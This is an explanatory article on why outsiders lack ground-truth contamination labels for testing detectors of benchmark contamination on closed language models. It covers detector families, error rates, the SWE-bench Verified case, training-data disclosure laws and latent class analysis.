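# Why there are no ground-truth labels for testing contamination detectors on closed language models

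## What a contamination label says and what a detector test needs

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure and compare language models. The comparison is fair only if the models were not trained on the questions. This is hard to guarantee because developers train models on enormous collections of text, much of it copied from the web, where many benchmarks also appear. Contamination means that a model's training data included benchmark material or a close variant of it.

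A contamination detector scores or flags a model and a benchmark for contamination, usually without access to the training data. A contamination label is the correct answer to whether a given model's training data contained a given item, split or benchmark. Testing a detector requires running it on cases where this label is already known. Almost nobody outside the developer has these labels for closed models, whose developers do not disclose their training data and which outsiders can usually reach only through an online service (an API).

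### One benchmark item and two kinds of label

SST-2 is a benchmark in which a model labels sentences from film reviews as favourable (1) or unfavourable (0). One of the sentences is "I love it!", and its answer is 1. *Data Contamination* (Magar and Schwartz, 2022) illustrates contamination by adding this sentence and its answer, as a single line, to a model's training text. The model may then answer 1 because it can judge the sentence or because it has memorised the line, and the score is the same either way. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares this to two students who both get 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other after seeing the answer key.

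Most machine learning papers call the "1" in this example the label and use "test labels" to mean the answer key. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024), for instance, separates "input contamination", where only the questions leaked, from "input+label contamination", where the answers leaked too. A benchmark that keeps its test labels private is hiding its answers, but only a contamination label shows whether a particular model trained on the questions.

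The label also depends on what counts as the same item. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) give an item x the label 1 (seen) for a model M if the model's training data D contains some text x′ for which b(x, x′) = 1, and 0 (unseen) otherwise. The researcher chooses the matching rule b. This rule may accept only exact copies or also accept rewordings, so two people with the same training data can give the same item different labels. Accepting rewordings makes sense because, as *Excess Separability* (2026) recounts, reworded benchmark items escape searches for shared word sequences but still raise scores.

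Angulo and colleagues use "contamination" more broadly, to include cases where the training data held only the document from which someone wrote the question, or where a model with web access looks up the answer during the test. The item itself was not in the training data in either case.

### What detectors measure, and what access they need

Most published detectors belong to one of five families.

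- Likelihood scores use the probability that a model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word). The popular Min-K% method averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens in an item, by default the lowest 20%, and treats a high average as a sign that the model has seen the text.
- In text completion, the auditor supplies the first part of an item and checks whether the model reproduces the rest.
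- Wording quizzes ask the model to pick the original text out of several altered versions. The *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023) makes its decoys by changing individual words.
- Order tests compare the probability of a benchmark in its published order with its probability after shuffling.
- Comparison with rewritten questions looks for a drop in the score once someone has reworded the questions or changed their numbers.

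The families differ in the access they require. With black-box access, the auditor sees only the model's text output, which is enough for completion, quizzes and rewritten questions. Likelihood scores and order tests in their usual form need gray-box access, where the auditor also sees token probabilities. With white-box access, the auditor has the model's weights as well. Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024) tried five detectors in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* and got Min-K% and order-test results for Llama 3, whose weights anyone can download, but none for GPT-4 or Claude 3. The lack of gray-box access matters because the existing methods that reach high accuracy depend on it, according to Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) in *Uncovering the Tells*.

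Access to a model is separate from disclosure of its training data, though the literature sometimes conflates the two. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025), for example, defines white-box detection as relying on full access to the model's architecture *or* its training data. The difference is crucial for testing a detector, because downloadable weights let an auditor run more kinds of detector but don't provide labels. Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including the downloadable Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, and had to guess the labels for those two from publication dates, as they did for GPT-4o. Fu and colleagues checked the ten leading models on one public leaderboard in October 2024 and found that none disclosed its training data.

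### Exposure, memorisation and score inflation

"The model is contaminated" can mean three things. Exposure means the item was in the training data. Memorisation means the model retains the item. Score inflation means the benchmark score rose above the model's real ability. Score inflation involves a comparison with something that did not happen, which Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* as what the model would have answered without contamination.

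Magar and Schwartz showed that how much a model memorises test items can differ from how much those items inflate its score. They trained BERT, an early language model, on Wikipedia text mixed with 100 copies of a sentiment benchmark, including half of its test items with their answers. They measured memorisation by hiding the answers and comparing how often the model filled them in correctly for seen and unseen items. Then they trained the model on the task in the ordinary way and compared its scores on the two halves. In one run with 600 million tokens of Wikipedia, the memorisation gap was 15 percentage points and the score gap was under 1. When the benchmark came early in training, the score gap was up to 17 points and the memorisation gap was smaller. Their memorisation measure, which they call a lower bound, can therefore miss retained material that still helps the score.

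A model can also be exposed to benchmark questions without its score being measurably inflated. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) put benchmark questions into a small model's training data 12 times each. When they trained the model on about 5 billion tokens, it scored 18 points higher on those questions than on held-out ones. With about 37 billion tokens, the difference fell within the margin of error, even though the exposure label is "seen" in both runs.

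Exposure can even lower a score. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole et al., 2025) trained models on known numbers of copies of several benchmarks. One of these, a test of common sense called WinoGrande, was inserted partly as fill-in-the-blank sentences and partly as multiple-choice questions. When items were inserted in one format and tested in the other, the model scored lower on them than on items it had never seen.

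These distinctions matter because different families of detectors respond to different things. Researchers usually present likelihood scores as tests of exposure, but the *Hubble* results suggest that the scores mostly follow memorisation. *Hubble* used Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K%, to try to separate seen from unseen items of MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. It reports AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random seen item above a random unseen one, with 0.5 for pure guessing. Although all the items in the training data count equally as seen, the AUC was 0.58 for items that occurred once, 0.94 for items repeated 16 times and 0.99 for items repeated 64 times.

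Completion tests and wording quizzes check even more directly for memorisation of the text. Order tests look at whether the model has memorised the benchmark's published order, which is taken as evidence that the whole file was in the training data. Comparing scores on the original and rewritten questions tests for inflation. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, illustrate this with small models trained on many copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. When the problems were reworded or their numbers changed, the same models did no better than models that had never been trained on the test.

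A detector of this last kind should find nothing in Bordt and colleagues' model after its longer training. That result is wrong if the label means exposure but correct if it means inflation. Readers can therefore learn little from a detector's reported accuracy unless the paper states which of the three meanings it used as the ground truth.

### Items, splits and whole benchmarks

A label must also specify whether it applies to one item, one split or the whole benchmark. Many benchmarks have a training split, which developers may use openly, and a test split, which they should not train on. A model may therefore have seen such a benchmark harmlessly, if it saw only the training split.

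Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested a detector that could tell that models knew a kind of text but not which portion of it they had trained on. The detector, CoDeC, is a gray-box method that checks whether a model becomes less confident about an item when another item from the same dataset is placed before it. They ran it on four sizes of Pythia, a family of models with public training data, using training and test splits from four sections of that data. CoDeC flagged every split for every model. Half of the splits were unseen, so it was right in 16 of 32 cases.

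Fu and colleagues label a whole benchmark fully contaminated if every item was seen, partially contaminated if at least one was seen, and clean if none were. A 500-item benchmark therefore gets the same "partially contaminated" label whether one item was seen or 499.

Some detectors cannot classify a single item as seen or unseen. In a quiz with four options, a model that has never seen the text still picks the original a quarter of the time, so only the rate over many items is informative. An order test also gives no result for a single item. Likelihood scores do give a number for each item. The technical literature calls the task of classifying single items "membership inference", with seen items called "members" and unseen items "non-members".

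### How a detector test works

Testing a detector requires a set of cases, some labeled contaminated and some labeled clean. The tester runs the detector on every case and flags those that score above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of contaminated cases that are flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of clean cases that are flagged.

False positives often occur because the missing text is easy to guess. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) gave seven models the first 80% of each problem from AIME 2026, a mathematics contest held after all seven were released. In 6.2% of the model–problem pairs, the model completed the problem word for word. AIME problems tend to end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess without having seen the problem.

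The invented test below has ten items and two detectors.

| Item | Contamination label | Score from detector A | Score from detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | seen | 95 | 80 |
| 2 | seen | 90 | 75 |
| 3 | seen | 55 | 70 |
| 4 | seen | 40 | 65 |
| 5 | seen | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | unseen | 60 | 95 |
| 7 | unseen | 50 | 50 |
| 8 | unseen | 45 | 45 |
| 9 | unseen | 35 | 40 |
| 10 | unseen | 30 | 35 |

Suppose the tester flags every item scoring above 52. Detector A then catches three of the five seen items and wrongly flags one of the five unseen ones, giving it a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 20%. Detector B catches four of the seen items, for a true positive rate of 80%, with the same false positive rate. Calculating these figures requires the labels in the second column.

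AUC needs no threshold, because it is the share of seen-unseen pairs in which the seen item has the higher score. Five seen and five unseen items make 25 pairs, and the seen item scores higher in 16 of them for each detector, so both have an AUC of 16/25, or 0.64. But detector A is more useful if the tester will tolerate no false alarms. Its threshold must then be at least 60, which still lets it catch two seen items, while detector B's must be at least 95, which lets it catch none.

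Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) made this argument about privacy attacks in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. They tested a simple detector on an image classifier, labeling an item as seen in training when the classifier's error on it was low. The detector was right 60% of the time on a balanced set, but only 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance, on the 1% of items it was most confident were training data. They recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%.

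The same standard suits contamination, because flagging a model amounts to accusing its developer. If 10 of 100 model-benchmark pairs were contaminated, a detector with detector A's rates at the threshold of 52 would flag 6 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 clean pairs, so three in four accusations would be false. A detector that caught only 40% of the contaminated pairs but had a false positive rate of 1% would make four correct accusations and about one false one.

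A detector can easily get a high true positive rate by flagging most passages, whether or not the model has seen them. Janicki and colleagues ran a wording quiz called DE-COP on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with passages from scientific papers. The quiz flagged 92% of the passages they presumed seen and 82% of those they presumed unseen, for an AUC of 0.55.

AUC also leaves a practical gap, because an auditor with one benchmark and one model needs a threshold to reach any verdict. Samuel and colleagues point out that the original work on Min-K% reported AUC figures but no threshold. Setting a threshold with a low false positive rate requires many clean cases. With five unseen items, as in the table, the lowest nonzero rate a tester can observe is 20%, and observing a rate of 1% requires at least 100 unseen items.

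## Why no benchmark is known to be fully contaminated or fully clean

To measure a detector's true and false positive rates on a model, a tester would ideally have one benchmark whose items were all in the training data and another whose items were not there in any form. Outsiders have neither for any closed model. They often have good evidence that a model saw part of a benchmark, but this leaves the other items without labels, and they have almost no way to prove that a model saw none of a benchmark.

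### From the web to the training data

Even a popular benchmark that has been on the public web for years may not be in a model's training data. A web page reaches a model only if the developer, or an archive the developer uses, collected the page and the developer then kept it. In *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, Li, Guerin and Lin (2023) measured how many such pages were missed at the collection stage for six multiple-choice benchmarks. They searched the web for each question together with its correct answer, then checked whether the matching pages were in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that often supplies most of a model's training text. Their search covered October 2020 to October 2023.

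| Benchmark | Where the questions come from | Items | Found online | Found in Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | Chinese academic tests | 1,346 | 618 | 616 (45.8%) |
| MMLU | academic tests | 13,987 | 4,285 | 4,077 (29.1%) |
| ARC (challenge set) | academic tests | 1,172 | 372 | 336 (28.7%) |
| HellaSwag | mainly WikiHow | 10,042 | 1,690 | 1,247 (12.4%) |
| CommonsenseQA | ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts | 1,221 | 44 | 20 (1.6%) |
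| WinoGrande | written from scratch | 1,267 | 54 | 14 (1.1%) |

No benchmark came close to 100%, and Common Crawl held only 14 of the 54 WinoGrande items that were online.

Common Crawl is also an imperfect guide to what any one model was trained on. Developers discard much of what they collect. OpenAI filtered public datasets for quality and safety and removed repeated text before training, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026). A benchmark missing from Common Crawl could also be in the training data if the developer downloaded the benchmark file itself. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists specialised datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where researchers also post benchmarks. Where a developer had not disclosed the dates of its training data, Li and colleagues had to assume that collection ran from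 January 2017 to the model's release.

### Overlap rates and the rules behind them

Developers can search the training data for benchmark items, usually by matching n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. They take every run of, say, 13 words in an item, look for each one in the training data, and count the item as contaminated if enough of them appear.

For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI flagged a benchmark item if it shared a single run of 13 words with the training data. According to Li and colleagues, this rule flagged over 90% of the items in QuAC, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP, which are all tests of reading comprehension. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave rates of roughly 21 to 25% for DROP and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The two DROP figures don't show whether exposure fell, because by then OpenAI was looking for a shared string of at least 50 characters, and the training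 data had changed too.

Even the 90% figure is weaker evidence of contamination than it appears. Li (2023) notes in *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* that items in QuAC and SQuAD consist of a Wikipedia passage and a question about it, and that GPT-3's training data included Wikipedia. A matching run of 13 words can lie entirely within the passage, so the rule can flag an item even if its question and answer were not in the training data.

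Whether a question counts as contaminated depends heavily on the rule used, as two hypothetical cases with a 30-word question show. In the first, the training data contains an exact copy of the question's first 15 words and nothing else from it. In the second, the training data contains the whole question with every tenth word changed.

| Rule for calling the question contaminated | First half copied exactly | Every tenth word changed |
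|---|---|---|
| Any run of 13 words is in the training data | contaminated (3 such runs) | clean (none) |
| At least 70% of its 8-word runs are there | clean (8 of 23) | clean (6 of 23) |
| More than 75% of its words are there, in order | clean (15 of 30) | contaminated (27 of 30) |

OpenAI used the first rule for GPT-3, and Google used the second for PaLM. The third is a simplified form of the rule that Li and colleagues adopted after exact matching missed too many copies. The first and third rules give opposite answers in both cases, even though the training data is known.

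Meta reported that more than 16% of MMLU items were contaminated in Llama 2, but the figure fell to about 11% when more than 80% of an item's tokens had to match. It gave such figures for only 2 of the more than 20 benchmarks on which it tested the model. Outsiders also cannot tell from these rates which items were contaminated, so the rates cannot serve as labels for testing a detector item by item.

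### What models could reproduce from SWE-bench Verified

If a model can reproduce a long and unusual piece of text word for word, it almost certainly saw that text in training. SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented recent case. It has 500 programming tasks, each built from a problem that developers had reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024 but has stopped reporting scores on it, and gave contamination as one of two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

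The other reason was faulty tests, which also provided the first clue of contamination. Some tests require a detail that the task description never mentions, such as the exact name of a new function. GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One came from the web framework Django, and its tests require a parameter called `edit_only`. While working on the task, the model wrote that Django had perhaps added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, information found in the project's release notes.

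OpenAI then searched every task for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models: a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the task description, the tests and the project's own fix (the "gold patch"), and could change its approach over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail each reply contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

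All three models reproduced material from some tasks. GPT-5.2 received part of one description and supplied the right file and method and the exact condition that the fix added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code that another fix had changed. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and gave details of the description and the corrected line of code. OpenAI concluded that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions.

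A model's reproduction of a task is strong evidence that the task was in its training data. But OpenAI reports reproduction only "for certain tasks" and does not say how many of the 500, so anywhere from a few to all of them could be contaminated. Under Fu and colleagues' scheme, the benchmark is at least partially contaminated, and nobody outside the companies can say more. The tasks that GPT-5 failed to draw out can't be labeled clean either, since a model may have seen a text once or twice without being able to recite it.

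It is also unclear what the models were trained on. Each gold patch is part of a public project's history, so a model could have learned it from the project without being trained on the benchmark. Gemini's answer from the ID alone doesn't settle this, because the ID contains the project's name and the number of the original code contribution. A tester who defines contamination as exposure to the solution would label the task "seen", but there would still be no label for whether the benchmark's own file was in the training data.

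OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, although the same search found some contamination there too. It found contamination much less often, and no model produced a complete patch word for word. OpenAI later reported that leading models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That rise could reflect better programming, growing exposure to the tasks, or both.

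### Why nobody can certify a benchmark as clean

A developer's search that finds no overlap between a benchmark and the training data is the closest thing to proof that the benchmark is clean. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 34 exams and found no contaminated questions in 4 of them, including the US bar exam. However, Li and colleagues point out that the search covered only the text used in pre-training, the first stage of training, and left out the data used in later fine-tuning. The search also required an exact match of 50 characters, so it could easily miss reworded questions.

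Outsiders cannot run such a search, so they usually rely on dates, because a model cannot have seen a benchmark that did not yet exist. This requires a firm end date for the training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) refers to "some data collected no later than 6 August 2026", which, read literally, leaves the rest undated. OpenAI released the model four weeks later, on 3 September. Anthropic gives different cut-offs for different datasets in Claude Opus 5, with some data from July 2026, the month of its release. The end date can also move after release if the developer trains the model further, and OpenAI applies its summary to all later releases of GPT-6 Astra as well as the first.

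A new benchmark may also consist of old material. SWE-bench appeared in 2023, but its bug reports and fixes were already public. Li unintentionally gives a smaller example. To estimate contamination, he compared how well a model predicted the benchmark, text that was probably in the training data, and "clean" text from after the model's release. He illustrates the last two with the December 2019 and September 2023 versions of the Wikipedia article on the rapper Kanye West. Both versions describe West's early work for a record label in the same 13 words, ending with "producing singles for", so GPT-3's overlap rule would flag the "clean" passage as contaminated by the old one.

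Rewording and translation make it even harder to establish that a benchmark is clean. A search for shared word sequences can miss a reworded item, and a search for the English wording will find nothing in a Chinese or French version. Developers deliberately collect text in many languages (Anthropic mentions even Basque and Breton), so translated versions could well be in a current model's training data.

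Models now also write part of the training data for other models. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the sources of artificial training text for GPT-6 Astra. An earlier model that has memorised a benchmark question may write a variant of that question into this text. The variant would then enter the next model's training data even if nobody copied the benchmark.

Developers use much of this material in post-training, the later stages of training in which they teach a model to follow instructions and solve particular kinds of tasks. People write some of it too. OpenAI has hired experienced professionals to create examples of real office work, and Anthropic uses prompts and preference judgements in reinforcement learning. These examples may resemble benchmark questions more closely than ordinary web pages do, because they too set a task and define a good answer. They are private,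 so outsiders cannot search them.

Finally, testing a closed model can itself expose a benchmark, because the researcher has to send the questions to the company's servers and companies train on some of what users send. OpenAI may use conversations from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, depending on the user's settings, and Anthropic may use chats and coding sessions if the user allows it. OpenAI's form does not mention prompts sent through the API, which is how researchers run most evaluations. A researcher can choose a service whose terms exclude training, but has to trust the company to follow them. A private benchmark that is clean when a researcher first uses it may therefore be contaminated for the next model.

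Some benchmarks are still very likely to be clean. If someone writes questions from scratch after a developer has finished training a model, and shows them to nobody before the test, that model almost certainly hasn't seen those exact questions, though it may have seen older ones that differ only slightly. If the model is downloadable, the tester can keep the original weights and run the test offline, but if it is closed, the tester has to trust the company that the version behind the API has not changed.

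### Whether the developer has exact labels

The developer has the training data and could in principle label every item. It can find exact copies by searching, although the amount of text is enormous, and both OpenAI and Anthropic report more than 10 trillion tokens for their recent models. Developers have run overlap searches since at least GPT-3, and a few open models come with training data that anyone can search. *Data Contamination Quiz* argues that even open training data would not be a practical solution, because checking every test item against it takes too much computing or manual work. This is too pessimistic about exact copies, but it is more convincing for near-copies, which often need a person to judge them.

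For these, the developer faces the same choice of rule as in the 30-word example, and complete access to the data doesn't make the choice easier. A strict rule misses rewordings, while a loose one catches items unrelated to the benchmark. Two school algebra problems may share every word except the numbers because someone adapted one from the other, or because both follow a standard textbook pattern.

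A text search also misses writing that appears only in images. OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 on images that contain writing, so a photographed exam paper could expose the model to a question that appears in none of the text files. Finding such a question would require extracting the text from more than a billion images.

OpenAI had access to GPT-5.2's training data, but it based its published case against SWE-bench Verified on what the model could reproduce. The company may have searched the data and kept the results private, or it may have found questioning the model more practical. It also wanted to compare GPT-5.2 with two competitors' models, whose training data it could not search. It did not publish a list of which tasks were in GPT-5.2's training data.

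### What disclosure laws require

Laws in the European Union and California now require developers to describe their training data publicly, but neither provides a contamination label for any benchmark item.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form they must fill in. The form covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning, which is more than OpenAI's overlap search for GPT-4 covered. But the Commission does not ask for details of specific data or works, arguing that the law requires only a summary and protects trade secrets. Its AI Office also will not check whether a provider used a particular piece of content.

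Providers have to name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning that it makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets they used for that type of content. A developer that used 1 trillion tokens from public text datasets would have to name only those with more than 30 billion tokens. MMLU has about 14,000 questions. Assuming 100 tokens per question, that is 1.4 million tokens, or about 1/20,000 of the threshold.

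OpenAI last updated its form for GPT-5.2 on 30 July 2026, five months after announcing that the model had been exposed to some SWE-bench solutions. The only dataset the form names is Common Crawl. It lists source code as a category, but doesn't name any benchmark or any of the 12 projects that SWE-bench's tasks came from.

Companies also leave out some of what the Commission does request. It asks for a list of the internet domains that supplied the most content, covering the top 10% for large companies. AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most of those using Common Crawl had not stated which version, although the archive changes with every new collection. By early December, according to AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*,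 the group had found 80 summaries and believed another 46 models should have one. It gave the summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 a D+ for usefulness.

Better compliance would help somewhat. With the version of Common Crawl and a list of domains, an outsider could work out which copies of a benchmark a developer might have collected, but not which copies survived filtering. The Commission also recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they took training content from a given domain. A benchmark's author could ask about the site that hosts it, and a "no" would rule out direct collection from that site. But providers can decline to answer, and they might still have collected copies from other sites.

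California's law, AB 2013, is less demanding. Since January 2026, section 3111 of the California Civil Code has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets under twelve headings, including the datasets' sources or owners, the approximate number of data points and the period of collection. None of the headings concerns individual texts. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* consists of a few short, general paragraphs about its systems and names no datasets. The company writes that it began collecting data in about 2018 and is still collecting it, and refers readers to its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, for more about their development. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects many other developers to base their disclosures on those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

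## What cannot be measured without labels

Anyone with API access can run a black-box detector on a closed model and count how many benchmarks it flags. Without contamination labels, this count does not show how often the detector is right or how much contamination there is. Researchers have looked for workarounds, such as comparing detectors with one another or checking whether models score higher on flagged items, but these rely on assumptions that are hard to check without labels.

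### One observed number and three unknowns

Suppose a tester runs a detector on a set of model–benchmark pairs. The share of pairs that it flags, q, consists of correct flags and false alarms:

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Here p is the share of contaminated pairs, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. The tester observes only q, and one equation cannot determine three unknowns. Testing more pairs gives a more precise value of q but does not add a second equation.

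Suppose two new detectors, A and B, are tested on the same 100 pairs. A flags 60 pairs, and B flags 30 of those 60. Neither flags the other 40. The table shows three situations that would each produce these results.

| Which pairs are contaminated | A's TPR | A's FPR | B's TPR | B's FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 60 that A flagged | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| The 30 that both flagged | 100% | 43% | 100% | 0% |
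| 50 pairs: half of those that both flagged, half of those that only A flagged and half of the rest | 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% |

If 60 pairs are contaminated, A can be perfect while B misses half of them. If 30 are contaminated, B can be perfect while A wrongly flags 30 of the 70 clean pairs. In the last row, both detectors flag clean pairs as often as contaminated ones, so both are useless. The tester sees the same flags in every case and cannot tell which detector is better, or whether either works.

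Knowing one of the rates would help. If A's false positive rate were 5%, at least 58 of the 100 pairs would have to be contaminated, because only a few of the 60 flags could be false alarms. But A's true positive rate could still be anywhere from about 60%, if nearly every pair is contaminated, to 100%.

The flagged share is also a poor estimate of how much contamination there is. In the earlier example, a detector with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 20% flagged 24 of 100 pairs, although only 10 were contaminated. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with screening tests, and Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, give a correction:

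p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With the right rates, the formula gives (0.24 − 0.20) / (0.60 − 0.20), or 10%. If the tester believed the false positive rate was 10% instead of 20%, it would give 28%. The correction therefore works only if the tester already knows the detector's error rates, which usually requires having tested the detector on labeled cases.

### Raw scores and negative results

Raw scores contain more information than flags, but they don't remove the problem. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) treat a benchmark's scores as a mixture of two distributions, one for seen items and one for unseen. They point out that if nothing is known about how unseen items score on the model, any set of scores could come from a clean benchmark. For example, if the scores form a high cluster and a low cluster, the high cluster could be the seen items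 or the items with the most predictable wording.

Seen items may also score exactly like unseen ones. If so, the exposure has left no trace in the outputs the auditor can observe, so no detector that relies on those outputs can do better than guessing.

This makes a negative result hard to interpret. Shihab and colleagues measure a detector's strength by its "efficacy", which is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen items' scores. They then estimate the smallest share of seen items that a test on a benchmark of m items can detect:

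smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (efficacy × √m)

The constant corresponds to a false positive rate of 5% and a power of 80%, so the test would detect contamination of that size four times out of five. On a benchmark of 500 items, a detector with an efficacy of 1 can detect contamination once the model has seen about 11% of the items. With an efficacy of 0.25, the model must have seen 44%, and with 0.1 the test would probably miss even a fully contaminated benchmark. The formula somewhat underestimates the number of items needed for small tests. When Shihab and colleagues tried it on small open models, tests with the calculated number of items had less than the intended power in all nine valid cases.

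Estimating a detector's efficacy requires items the model has seen in training and matched controls, which are unseen items from the same distribution. Outside auditors of closed models generally have neither, so Shihab and colleagues conclude that these auditors cannot determine the detector's efficacy or the share of seen items without further assumptions. For example, if an auditor reports no contamination in a 500-item benchmark, the model could have seen none of the items or 40% of them.

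### Agreement between detectors

Without ground-truth labels, testers can still compare detectors with one another. Samuel and colleagues compared five detectors on eight benchmarks, using GPT-4 (the June 2023 version), Claude 3, Llama 2 and Llama 3, all now several generations old.

Four of the detectors were a wording quiz, a text completion test, Min-K% and an order test. The fifth was the paper's own quiz, in which the model gets one benchmark item and must pick which of four others comes next in the published file. Only the two quizzes and the completion test worked on GPT-4 and Claude 3.

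The table gives some of the results. Guessing would score 25% at best on either quiz. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong on the order test if the model had no preference for the published order, so a low value suggests contamination.

| Model and benchmark | Wording quiz | Next-item quiz | Completions matching the original (of 10) | Order test p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
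| GPT-4, HumanEval | 83% | 36% | 0 | unavailable |
| Claude 3, GSM8K test split | 91% | 16% | 0 | unavailable |
| Llama 3, HumanEval | 85% | 31% | 0 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3, IMDB test split | 41% | 86% | 0 | 0.21 |

GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems and IMDB of film reviews. Claude 3 identified the original wording of GSM8K problems nine times in ten, but it scored below chance on their order and completed none of them. For Llama 3 on IMDB, the two methods used to detect memory of the published order gave conflicting results. The model almost always picked the correct next review in a quiz, but the order test found no significant preference for the published order. The order test may have been too weak, since Samuel and colleagues ran it on only 100 items to reduce computation. The quiz may also have been too easy, for instance if neighbouring reviews discuss the same film.

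The completion test's own two criteria disagreed for GPT-4 on both the training and test splits of ARC, a set of science questions. The first criterion flags a benchmark if at least one of ten completions matches the original exactly or two nearly match. The second is a p-value for whether naming the benchmark in the prompt brings the completions closer to the original. The training split had one exact match but a p-value of 0.47, while the test split had no matches but a p-value of 0.03.

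Samuel and colleagues also calculated how similarly the detectors ranked the cases. A rank correlation of 1 means two detectors put the cases in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other. Nine of the ten correlations were between −0.2 and 0.1, and the tenth, between the wording quiz and Min-K%, was 0.32.

The sign of these correlations doesn't reliably show whether two detectors agree, because a high quiz score and a low p-value both suggest contamination. The 0.32 may even reflect mild disagreement. The paper reports its Min-K% averages as positive numbers, but they are averages of log probabilities, which are never positive, so it probably left out the minus signs. If so, a larger number means less probable text, and the wording quiz tended to suggest contamination where Min-K% suggested the opposite. The paper also lists only 31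 results for this pair of detectors, all from Llama models, one of which the researchers had deliberately contaminated. A correlation of 0.32 could easily arise by chance in a sample that small.

Samuel and colleagues conclude that the methods "cannot all be simultaneously correct". This is right if they all measure the same thing, but a detector of exposure and a detector of score inflation can give different results and both be correct.

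When two detectors answer the same question, each disagreement proves that one of them is wrong but not which one. Detectors A and B disagreed about 30 pairs, so they made at least 30 errors between them, but either detector could have made all 30. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) shows how easily researchers can settle such disagreements in favour of their own method. This study of tabular datasets found signs of contamination with its own tests where an earlier method, based on word-for-word reconstruction, had not. It takes the difference as evidence that contamination can be present even when reconstruction fails. That is plausible, but false alarms from the new tests would produce the same difference.

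Detectors can share the same weakness, so agreement among them does not prove that a result is correct, and a majority vote does not fix errors that most of them make. For example, an item with a predictable ending could produce a false positive on both a likelihood score and a completion test. Likewise, if a model saw an item once and retained nothing, every detector that relies on the model's outputs will miss it.

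### Latent class analysis

Medical researchers often have to evaluate a test when no perfect test exists to compare it with. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed how to estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests by giving both to the same people in two populations, where the disease is more common in one than the other. The method, a form of latent class analysis, treats each person's true condition as a hidden ("latent") variable and finds the error rates that best explain the results.

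Applied to contamination, the two tests would be two detectors. The two populations could be a group of old benchmarks, where contamination is probably common, and a group of new ones, where it is probably rarer. For each benchmark there are four possible outcomes: both detectors flag it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The shares of the four outcomes add up to 100%, so each group supplies three independent numbers and therefore three equations. The equation for the share that both detectors flag is:

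share flagged by both = p × TPR₁ × TPR₂ + (1 − p) × FPR₁ × FPR₂

The unknowns are the two error rates of each detector and the contaminated share of each group.

| Design | Equations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One detector, one group | 1 | 3 |
| Two detectors, one group | 3 | 5 |
| Two detectors, two groups | 6 | 6 |
| Three detectors, one group | 7 | 7 |

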